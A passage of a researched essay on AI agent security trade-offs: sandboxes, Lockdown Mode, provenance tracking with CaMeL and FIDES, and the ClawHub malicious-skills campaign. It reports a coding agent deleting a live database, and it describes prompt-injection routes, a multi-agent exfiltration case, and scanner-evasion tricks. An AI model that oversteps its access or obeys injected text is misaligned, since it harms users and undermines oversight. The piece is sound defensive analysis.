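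Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine because connectors inside it were harder to audit, broke when it was updated, and couldn't work with programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Corporate security teams complained that the isolation also prevented their software from monitoring the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

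Users and deployers do most of the set-up work. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages that Anthropic tells users to install. Someone then has to decide which folders and servers the agent may use, and update that list whenever a new task needs another. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* puts four layers of protection around Claude Code, and its guide explains how to find which layer caused an unexpected refusal, though a developer in a hurry may prefer to switch the protection off.

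Configuring a sandbox takes work, but it can save time later. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use, because commands that stay within the boundary don't need approval. A developer who used to see 100 prompts would see 16. People outside Anthropic may see a smaller reduction if their work needs more exceptions or if they are less comfortable configuring a sandbox, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Still, it is good evidence that a security control can make a product more convenient. If people read prompts less carefully when there are more of them, they might also read the remaining 16 more closely.

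### What ChatGPT loses in Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a useful example of how isolation removes features from a product, because OpenAI lists what the mode turns off. OpenAI launched it on February 13, 2026, with *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode targets the last step of a data theft, the request that sends the data out.

For this reason, ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode can browse only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. A live request can leak data even if the user only wanted to read something, because a web address can carry stolen text. With cached pages, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, but search results may be out of date or missing.

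OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. The mode disables agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT investigates a question across many sources. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. On personal accounts, the mode also stops ChatGPT from accessing connected services live or making changes to them where this conflicts with the mode's protections. Memory, image generation and manual file uploads still work.

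At launch, Lockdown Mode was available only to organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and their administrators decided who got it. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users didn't need it. On June 4, OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users* confirms that this included the Free plan, so a paid plan is no longer required, although availability still varies by account. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat.

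Some risk remains even with Lockdown Mode on. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a cached page can still contain an injection, which might distort an answer even if no data gets out. In workspaces run by an administrator, the mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so data may still leak through an app that can write where an attacker can read. The mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

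How much function someone loses depends on what they use ChatGPT for. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries would barely notice, while someone who books travel with it would lose most of what they wanted it for. OpenAI may well be right that most people would dislike the mode as a default, but that doesn't show they need every feature it removes.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced a milder measure, an "Elevated Risk" label for certain network features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. These features carry dangers that the industry has not fully addressed. Developers who give Codex internet access, for example, see the label next to an explanation of the risks. The labeled features still work, and OpenAI plans to remove each label once the protections for that feature are good enough.

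According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, features that carry the label are also optional, early-access offerings that the company's standard warranties don't cover. Users can probably judge whether a task needs internet access, but it is much harder for them to judge how likely an attack is, and the label doesn't include an estimate.

### Real trade-offs and free improvements

On a graph of how much each feasible version of a product can do and how secure it is, the best versions would form a frontier, along which more security always means less function. A product below the frontier could become more secure without its users losing anything. The frontier's position depends on the user's task, since removing a feature doesn't affect someone who never uses it.

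Several of the changes described so far fall on one side or the other.

| Change | What it prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Browse only cached pages | Secrets leaving in live web requests | Current information |
| Stop the agent from editing its configuration | The agent loosening its own limits | Automatic changes to settings and extensions |
| Keep local connectors inside a virtual machine | A bad connector reaching the rest of the computer | Connectors that need programs on that computer |
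| Have a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine reject requests to Anthropic that lack the machine's own session key | Uploads to an attacker's account | Nothing the product needs |
| Read a project's settings only after the user trusts it | Hidden commands running at start-up | Nothing |

The first three are real trade-offs, at least with current designs. The fourth is how Anthropic repaired the Cowork flaw. The last comes from a set of flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project that contained a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook before prompting the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by putting the prompt first.

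A sandbox that allows more than its task requires also leaves a product below the frontier. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a configuration that let the agent change live data during development work, which the developer could presumably have done on a copy. Default isolation varies widely between platforms. In the same survey, the coding agent Aider had no sandbox, while Codex ran in a container without network access.

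Some trade-offs exist only because another company hasn't built something better. Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns it into searchable text, which can include private messages. According to a December 2025 talk by Udbhav Tiwari and Meredith Whittaker of the encrypted messaging service Signal, the only protection in Microsoft's documentation that Signal could use was a copy-protection feature that streaming services use to prevent recording. Turning it on stopped Recall from capturing Signal, but it also blocked screen sharing and made the app much harder to use with the screen readers that some disabled people depend on.

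In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker ask operating-system makers for an official way to mark an app as off limits to agents. If the marking didn't affect screen readers, Signal could have the same protection without excluding people who rely on them. Signal can't build this itself because Microsoft controls the operating system.

Even a security improvement that has no downside for users takes engineering time, because someone has to find the flaw, fix it and test the fix. Anthropic reports that the established parts of its sandboxes, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, have held up, while the parts it built itself have failed. Reviewing custom-built parts takes time that could go into new features, and customers are unlikely to notice if a company skips the review. A company that rejects a security measure because it would make the product less useful may be giving customers what they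 want. It can't use that excuse for leaving out an improvement with no downside for users, although it may not have found the flaw yet.

### Does a limited agent stop being an agent?

Sarah Myers West, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, attributes to Whittaker and Tiwari the much more pessimistic view that limits on autonomy and access to data remove the capabilities that make something an agent. If so, there is little point in looking for ways to improve security without making the product less useful, because any limit strong enough to matter would destroy the product.

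In the transcript of the talk, published as Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker's own words are milder. She accepts that one can run an agent in a sandbox and cut off everything but email. She objects that this "limits its agency" and leaves it with a much narrower role than the all-purpose "robot butler" of the marketing. In her view, the more data a system can access, the more of an agent it is. But she argues that a system that stops to ask permission at every step is not an agent at all.

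Her example is an agent booking a trip from Paris to Berlin, which might take hundreds of requests involving the user's bank account, calendar, airline account and identity details. The agent can't book anything without that access, and if it asks about each request, the user might as well do the booking. But if it has the access and can act without asking, it is exposed to prompt injection, which she and Tiwari regard as built into the way language models work.

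The argument is much weaker for tasks that need little access. A coding agent fixing a failing test mainly needs the project folder and the tools to run the test. In a sandbox with no network, it can still read the code, edit it and rerun the test until it passes. It still chooses its own steps and uses tools to reach a goal, which is what people normally mean by an agent. Code that claude.ai runs to analyze an uploaded spreadsheet needs even less access, since it never touches the user's computer.

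Coding also shows that limiting an agent's access can allow it more autonomy. Claude Code's sandbox restricts where commands can write and what they can contact, so the agent needs fewer approvals. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that it can run unattended. By Whittaker's own test of acting without confirmation, the isolated agent is more of an agent than one that can access the whole laptop but must keep asking for approval. This doesn't hold for every coding task. Many need to download packages or look something up, and the project folder may itself contain secrets. A short allowlist can meet some of those needs, but it carries the risks that the Cowork flaw exposed.

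Lockdown Mode is better evidence for Whittaker's side. OpenAI disables agent mode entirely in Lockdown Mode instead of restricting it, which suggests that it couldn't find a version both safe enough and useful enough to keep. But administrators can leave selected apps on for people in Lockdown Mode, so OpenAI does allow some partial access.

Whittaker is therefore right about the general assistant that companies advertise, but the broader claim that Myers West reports doesn't hold for agents in general. A company that sells one assistant for everything will want broad access by default, even from people whose tasks need very little.

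The invoice assistant falls in between. The firm loses nothing by putting the payroll and the director's bank login out of the assistant's reach, but the access the job requires is enough for a forged invoice to cause a payment. A sandbox can't separate forged invoices from genuine ones, because both arrive in the same inbox.

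## Data provenance inside an agent

Software can often tell a forged invoice from a genuine one if it has a record of where the account number came from. An ordinary agent loses this information when it adds a number from the supplier register and one from an email to its context (the text the model is working from), because the context doesn't track the source of each number.

In an agent, the provenance of each piece of content in the context covers who supplied it and what it may therefore influence. For instance, a stranger's email may shape a summary of the day's mail but not determine where the agent sends money. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

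Provenance records where data came from, not whether it is true. The stranger may be right about the account number, and the firm's own register may contain a typing error. A content filter reads the text and estimates whether it is an attack, whereas a provenance rule ignores the wording and so treats a polite forgery the same as a crude one. Logs can also record origins, but they help an investigator after the money has gone, while a provenance rule has to work before the payment.

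### Information-flow control

Agent developers have borrowed the main technique, information-flow control, from research dating to the 1970s on ordinary software. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides it into three steps: labeling the data, carrying the labels along with the data, and checking them before the agent acts.

Each input gets two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public or private, or a list of the people who may read the data.

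When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written too. The people who may read a reply based on both messages are

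{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send that reply to Marco without approval. The rule prevents a leak here even though nobody is attacking.

Before each action, a policy engine, an ordinary program outside the model, checks the labels against a rule and then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it. Data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

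The hard part is carrying labels through a language model, because its output could depend on anything in its context. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes after reading a stranger's email is untrusted, but then one email blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The two best-known systems keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Both build on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

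In CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, the planner writes a complete program before it sees any outside data. Whenever the program calls a tool, CaMeL checks where each value came from and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, who may read it. An email can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

A sandbox has to let email out when the agent's job requires it, and tracking data provenance closes that gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL can block even a plausible message because of where its contents came from.

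FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and hides data in variables only when that data would make its context less trusted. The planner can open a variable, but this restricts what it may do afterwards. It can also ask the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. For example, the answer to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" is yes or no, which is too short to contain an attacker's instructions, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

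If the labels and rules are right, injected text can't make either system take an action that the rules forbid. It can still corrupt what the quarantined model writes, so a malicious email could produce a false summary. FIDES also doesn't hide which tools the agent calls, so an outsider who can observe this may be able to infer something about private data. Both systems assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If the bookkeeper pastes a stranger's email into her request, both systems treat its text as hers, which is the same weakness that *Ajar* exposed in auto mode.

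Labels can also get lost between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL to protect a database agent, a messaging agent and a coordinator, then asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The instruction had no effect on the database agent or the coordinator, whose planners never received it. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the outside address.

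The researchers fixed this with a separate channel for untrusted values. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the new channel. The flaw therefore rarely mattered there, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

### When a supplier changes banks

Suppose the bookkeeper types "Pay the printer's September bill", and the inbox contains a message, apparently from the printer, with a new account number. The firm might set its rules like this:

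| Value | Source | Label | May it determine the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printer's name | The bookkeeper's request | Trusted | Yes |
| The amount, $1,840 | The emailed invoice | Untrusted | Yes, up to a cap |
| The old account number | The supplier register | Trusted | Yes |
| The new account number | The email | Untrusted | No |

The quarantined model extracts the new account number, which keeps the email's untrusted label. If the assistant tries to pay that account, the policy engine blocks the payment because the rule requires a trusted number, however convincing the email is.

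The firm has to accept untrusted amounts, because its bills arrive by email and a stricter rule would stop every payment. It still needs the cap, since a forged bill could make it overpay the real printer.

The wording of the request also matters. If the bookkeeper types "Pay whatever is due", the supplier's name comes from an email, and under strict rules an account number that the assistant looks up by that name also becomes untrusted. The assistant would then refuse to pay even routine bills. FIDES's limited answers could avoid this by letting the quarantined model choose only from the suppliers in the register. An attacker might still influence which supplier the firm pays, but couldn't add a new account.

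If the printer really has changed banks, its genuine email gets the same label as a forged one, and the assistant refuses to pay the new account. More detailed labels wouldn't help much, because a thief who has broken into the printer's mailbox can send from the right address. The bookkeeper can phone the printer on a number the firm already has, then update the register. A careful firm would do this even without an agent, but it takes time and delays the printer's payment.

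Letting the user vouch for the email would be quicker. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this endorsement. In its example, a harmless email contains a list of ten tasks, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a bookkeeper who endorses a forged email has approved everything in it.

### How many tasks the agent still completes

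Most researchers test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 ordinary tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without an attack, the agents completed these percentages:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
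| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

When the researchers added attacks, 152 succeeded against the agent without checks. None succeeded against either agent with checks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES completed some of the tasks that the checks otherwise prevented, except in travel, where the rules already let most tools work with untrusted data.

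Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids however capable the model is. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or fetched data it didn't need. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent on GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer on o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are old, so current ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

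Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, object that such comparisons are unfair because they count only the tasks the protected agent finishes without help, while the unprotected agent acts as though a person had approved everything. Real products often ask for approval before consequential actions. An ordinary agent that did so, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, completed 24.3 percent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES. Across all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

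PRUDENTIA, the paper's own system, completed 59.1 percent of tasks without approval. It gives the planner the rules so that the planner can search for a route that doesn't break them. On the newer o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7.

Provenance can therefore make an agent more convenient by reducing approval prompts, as Claude Code's sandbox did. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject the malicious actions they are asked about. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a system that passes difficult cases to a person may be less safe in practice than in this test.

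Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo at comparable task performance. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30 percent of ordinary tasks, half as many as a lighter defense that marks untrusted text for the model. *MetaPermit* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In the CaMeL runs it examined on the model MiniMax-M2.7, the program usually retrieved the information and then stopped before doing what the user wanted. An agent that never reaches the payment step can't send money to an attacker, so a low attack rate is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

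*AgentSys* and *MetaPermit* both propose rivals to CaMeL, so their researchers may have put less effort into tuning CaMeL. The choice of model probably matters more, because CaMeL depends on a planner that can write a correct program. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on five models and found that the drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller with more capable models.

For small models, the trade-off between security and task completion is still severe. *CapLite* (2026) presents a version of the idea that doesn't require the model to write the security rules or programs itself. This version blocked every attack, while 20 of 13,935 got past CaMeL, but under attack both completed only about 29 percent of the user's tasks. Three more permissive defenses completed 35 to 41 percent and let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

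Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect, because the planner has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare branches for screens the agent might encounter, such as one with a cookie banner. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. They report that the protected agent retained up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked, and 28 percent with one attempt. A fake cookie banner could still send the agent to an attacker's site, because clicking on such banners was already in the plan.

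### Time and computation

CaMeL also makes the agent slower and more expensive. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL. *ToolFence* (2026) timed 200 AgentDojo cases on Qwen3-max. CaMeL raised the average time from 6.3 seconds to 81.7 because its planner often has to rewrite its program. ToolFence's own simpler checks raised it only to 10.3. CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost.

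The overhead also depends on the kind of agent. In the computer-use tests, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because its planner reprocessed the whole history at every step. The invoice assistant could easily take another 75 seconds over a bill that isn't due until Friday, but someone waiting in a chat window would find that delay hard to accept.

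### What Anthropic's classifier cannot see

Some defenses against injection work by discarding the information needed to trace where data came from. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive tool results, so it couldn't determine whether the invoice assistant had found an account number in the register, copied it from a stranger's email or invented it. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for better resistance to injection.

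Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the tool results and the agent's own messages, but the classifier got worse at catching agents that overreached. The company suspects the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's account of events more influence. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

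In auto mode, a separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. The probe is a content filter, so a routine email with a new account number might not trigger it. Any warning goes to the agent, not to the classifier.

Delegation causes the same problem here as it did for CaMeL. When one Claude agent gives work to another, the classifier that monitors the second agent treats the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before handing it over and reviews the second agent's actions before returning its results.

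A platform could avoid this conflict by showing the classifier the labels and hiding the text, since a label such as "untrusted, from email" contains none of the attacker's words. It would first need reliable labels, though. An ordinary agent reads a value and writes it out again in its next tool call, which breaks the connection to the source. CaMeL and FIDES preserve that connection by making the planner work with variables, which also makes tasks harder for the model.

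### Why few products track provenance

Microsoft has gone furthest in putting these ideas into products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental, optional part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental support for FIDES that users have to turn on.

GitHub's connector can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Once an agent has read a stranger's comment and some private code, a policy based on these labels can stop it from posting in public, which keeps Willison's three conditions for data theft from all being met. The labels are crude, since code that an employee copied from a stranger into a private repository would count as trusted. Copilot CLI also applies its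 rules to only some of GitHub's tools and doesn't yet support other connectors.

Most connectors supply no labels. Microsoft offers a gateway that can add them, but for every tool, a developer has to specify the structure of the results, write a function that carries the labels through, and write or choose a policy. If the developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework treats its output as trusted and public, so an attacker's text from that tool would pass the check. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. A stricter default would be safer, but existing agents might refuse many legitimate actions until somebody labeled their tools.

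Permission prompts and sandboxes need much less cooperation than provenance tracking, because a platform can ask before any command, and an operating system can restrict any program, without knowing where the data came from. Provenance technology is also less mature. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists slowness and the lack of sound rules for relaxing labels among the open problems. *Operationalizing CaMeL* explains that CaMeL's programs are hard to verify in advance because its restricted version of Python keeps some of the language's unpredictable features.

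A lack of incentive may contribute to slow adoption. Users notice when an agent refuses to pay a bill, but not when a label prevents a theft. But even a platform that cared only about convenience would want provenance if it reduced approval requests as much as it did in the tests by Kolluri and colleagues. Microsoft took about a year to get from the FIDES paper to an experimental release, and it probably had an easier job than most, since its email and document systems already record who may read what. For now, technical obstacles seem to be the larger cause.

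Microsoft plans to propose standard labels for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connectors. If connectors adopt the labels and platforms still leave the checks off by default, a lack of incentive will become the more likely explanation.

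## Connectivity and open extension markets

The Model Context Protocol lets a developer write a connector once and offer it to any platform that supports the standard. Connections are much of what people want from an agent. An invoice assistant that can read email but can't connect to the bank account leaves the bookkeeper to pay every bill herself. But each new connection may also bring in text from strangers, send data out, or both.

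### Why platforms open early

A product has a network effect when each person who joins makes it more valuable to the others. On an agent platform, this effect is mostly between users and developers. Users prefer the platform with more connectors and extensions, and developers write for the platform with more users. If only one platform has an extension for a firm's accounting program, the firm will probably choose that platform, which gives the next developer slightly more reason to write for it.

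Early users are valuable because they tend to stay. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that leaving a general-purpose agent will be harder than leaving a website, because the agent may have spent years learning about its user. A rival that opened later with safer extensions would have to persuade people to give up what their current agent has learned about them.

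Vetting costs a platform the most growth at the start. Suppose developers submit 100 extensions a day and checking each one takes a week. After ten days, a market that publishes immediately offers 1,000 extensions, while one that checks first offers 300. After a year the totals are 36,500 and 35,800, a gap of 2 percent that few users would notice. So the delay hurts most in the weeks when a platform is least likely to have reviewers or scanning tools. (The example assumes enough reviewers to keep up. With a backlog, the slower market would fall further behind.)

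### Counting the routes for stolen data

Two of Willison's three conditions for data theft depend on connections: a way in for the attacker's text and a way out for the data. If any connected service can bring in hostile text and any other can carry data out, the number of routes among *n* services is the number of ordered pairs:

*n*(*n* − 1)

Three services give 3 × 2 = 6 routes by which an attack can enter through one service and leave through another. Ten services give 10 × 9 = 90, and an eleventh would add 20 more. Each pair of services counts twice because an attack that enters by email and leaves through the shared drive is different from one that enters through the drive and leaves by email.

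The formula leaves out services that can do both jobs alone, such as email. Including them gives *n*² routes, which is 9 for three services and 100 for ten.

But the formula usually overstates the risk, because many services can't both bring in hostile text and carry data out. A better count multiplies the number of services where strangers can place text by the number that can carry data to strangers. If four of the ten can bring in hostile text and three can carry data out, there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes, including any through a single service. Connecting a payroll system that no outsider can write to and that can't send anything adds no routes, though it adds data worth stealing.

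Twelve routes do not make a theft twelve times as likely as one route does, because the routes share weaknesses and strengths. If the model ignores a malicious email, for example, all three routes that start with email fail together. Opening only the services a task needs also removes routes, and labels on content can block a route while leaving both services connected. Counting routes still helps in deciding what to disconnect. In this example, removing one way out closes four routes, while removing one way in closes three.

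### How OpenClaw grew

Thoughtworks traces OpenClaw to a WhatsApp integration that let people direct a coding agent from an app they already used. Plugins for email, calendars and web browsing followed. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* reports that in early 2026 the project, then called Clawdbot, gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in a week. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they are better evidence of interest than of use.

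Researchers, including Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, soon found exposed gateways, excessive permissions, and passwords and keys stored as plain text. An exposed gateway is especially serious because, according to Thoughtworks, anyone who can reach the port where OpenClaw takes commands can control the agent and use all its permissions.

Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on its managed systems but doubted it could do so indefinitely if such agents proved as productive as their advocates claimed. Even a cautious deployer thus expected the usefulness of the connections to make its security rules harder to maintain.

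OpenClaw's extensions, called skills, come from a marketplace named ClawHub. Unit 42 points out that OpenClaw doesn't isolate a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account more than a week old, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

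### The attack on ClawHub

Attackers began exploiting the market almost immediately. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates the first wave, of at least 14 skills, to January 27–29, 2026. By February 1, ClawHub and GitHub together hosted more than 230 malicious packages.

The attackers disguised their skills as tools users were looking for, such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and links to Google's office software. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that the documentation for most of these skills told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, this meant pasting in a command that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, users downloaded a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus scans couldn't inspect.

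Koi Security, which sells protection for this kind of software, then audited all 2,857 skills on the market and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The low price of malware favored the attackers. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for roughly $500 to $1,000 a month, which is at most about $3 for each of the 335 listings.

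OpenClaw's creator first responded by letting users report suspicious skills. ClawHub then began automatically screening skills with VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and with a tool called ClawScan. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious.

Some malicious skills still got through. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that nobody had blocked:

- Two claimed to be assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the first campaign to install a program that steals data from Macs.
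- One hid its malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip files that large.
- One claimed to compare financial products but always recommended them through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token at the lowest price before passing any on to them.

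ClawHub's failure to catch the first pair is the hardest to excuse, because more than 300 skills in the original campaign had used the same pattern. Its audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other. Its failure to remove the padded file is nearly as bad, since JFrog, another security company, had disclosed the file in March and people could still download it in mid-May.

The financial adviser skill contained no conventional malware. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

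After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts involved. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't show how often the screening failed.

### Why the counts differ

Other security companies published their own figures. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate, VPN Central reports a count by the Chinese company Antiy, and Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) summarizes a Snyk audit.

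| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | Malicious skills among all those listed at the start of February | 341 of 2,857, or 11.9 percent |
| Bitdefender | Skills with malicious payloads among those it analyzed from the first few weeks | About 17 percent |
| Antiy | Malicious packages linked to 12 accounts by February 5 | 1,184 |
| Snyk | Skills that exposed passwords or access keys to the model | 283 of 3,984, or 7.1 percent |
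| Unit 42 | Malicious skills still unblocked between February and May | 5 |

Snyk measured something different from the other companies because it counted skills that expose passwords, which a careless developer can do without meaning any harm. The other differences probably come from timing, which skills each company examined, and what it called malicious. In a market this young, a few days could change the result a great deal. Antiy's total was more than three times Koi's, and a single account had uploaded 677 of the packages Antiy counted.

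Koi's figure of 11.9 percent also depends almost entirely on one group of attackers. Without the 335 skills from the main campaign, 6 of the remaining 2,522 were malicious, or about 0.2 percent. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how many publishers were dishonest, or to how common malicious skills are in other markets. It also doesn't show how many people installed a malicious skill, because a listing may have thousands of downloads or none.

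All five companies sell security products or services, so alarming numbers are good publicity for them. Not all of them are independent of one another, since Unit 42's report lists a Koi product among those that protect Palo Alto's customers. The percentages therefore deserve more suspicion than the reports of malware. The attacks are well established, because Unit 42 published file fingerprints and server addresses that others can check, and OpenClaw removed the skills Unit 42 reported.

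### What an open-source project says about motive

OpenClaw makes it harder to blame loose security defaults on the profit motive. It began as an open-source project that anyone could run without paying its creator, yet it still combined broad access with an extension market where almost anyone could publish.

The simplest explanation may be that people wanted an agent that could do things, and broad access was the easiest way to build one. Small projects also tend to lack security staff, which would fit ClawHub's reliance on outside companies for much of its screening. Open-source communities generally value letting strangers contribute without asking permission.

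Competition could still be a cause. A free project can compete for users, contributors and attention, and it gains from the network effect by opening early, just as a company does. But OpenClaw shows that removing the profit motive wouldn't be enough to produce careful defaults. A company might even do better, because it can pay reviewers and has customers to lose.

### What each check proves

An extension market can check who published a package, whether anyone has altered it, and what it does. The usual methods give quite different assurances.

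| Check | What it proves | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | That a particular person or company controls the account | Bad intentions; stolen accounts | Mostly once per publisher |
| Signing | That the package hasn't changed since the holder of a secret key signed it | Malware that the key holder signed | Almost none |
| Automatic scanning | That the scanner found nothing it recognizes as dangerous | New tricks, skipped files, material fetched later | Usually short |
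| Human review | That a reviewer saw nothing wrong in that version | Well-hidden code; later changes | Longest, and repeated for each update |

ClawHub's one-week rule made publishers wait but didn't establish who owned the account. Verified identities would make it harder for a banned publisher to return, but would put off some honest developers who prefer to stay anonymous. Limiting how much a new account can publish would burden them less. A cap of ten skills per account would have limited the 12 accounts Antiy identified to 120 skills in total, although the attackers could have tried to open more accounts.

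Signing wouldn't have stopped the campaign, because the attackers could have signed their own skills. It helps when someone breaks into an honest developer's account and replaces a package but doesn't have the developer's signing key.

Human review is slow. At half an hour per skill, checking the 2,857 skills that Koi audited would take one reviewer about 1,430 hours, or 36 working weeks. Unit 42 recommends reading a package line by line, which could take much longer, and every update would need another review.

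But ClawHub had options between that and no checking. Koi finished its audit within a week of the first known malicious upload. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub* (2026) notes that an OpenClaw bot named Alex helped. Koi's job may have been easier than a normal review because so many of the skills followed one pattern. Even so, a rough check before publication seems to have been feasible, and it would probably have caught most of the campaign.

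Some improvements would slow hardly anyone. ClawHub could hold back any file too large to scan, since few legitimate skills need a 22-megabyte text file. It could also publish new skills immediately but have OpenClaw run them in a sandbox, without passwords or network access, until someone has reviewed them. A skill that reformats documents would still work from the first day, and it seems reasonable to make one that handles payments wait for review.

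### Connectors that change after installation

Connectors built on the Model Context Protocol raise many of the same problems. Servers, the programs that provide an agent's tools, can run locally on the user's machine or remotely on someone else's. Unit 42 says many of the most useful servers are open-source projects maintained by untrusted third parties.

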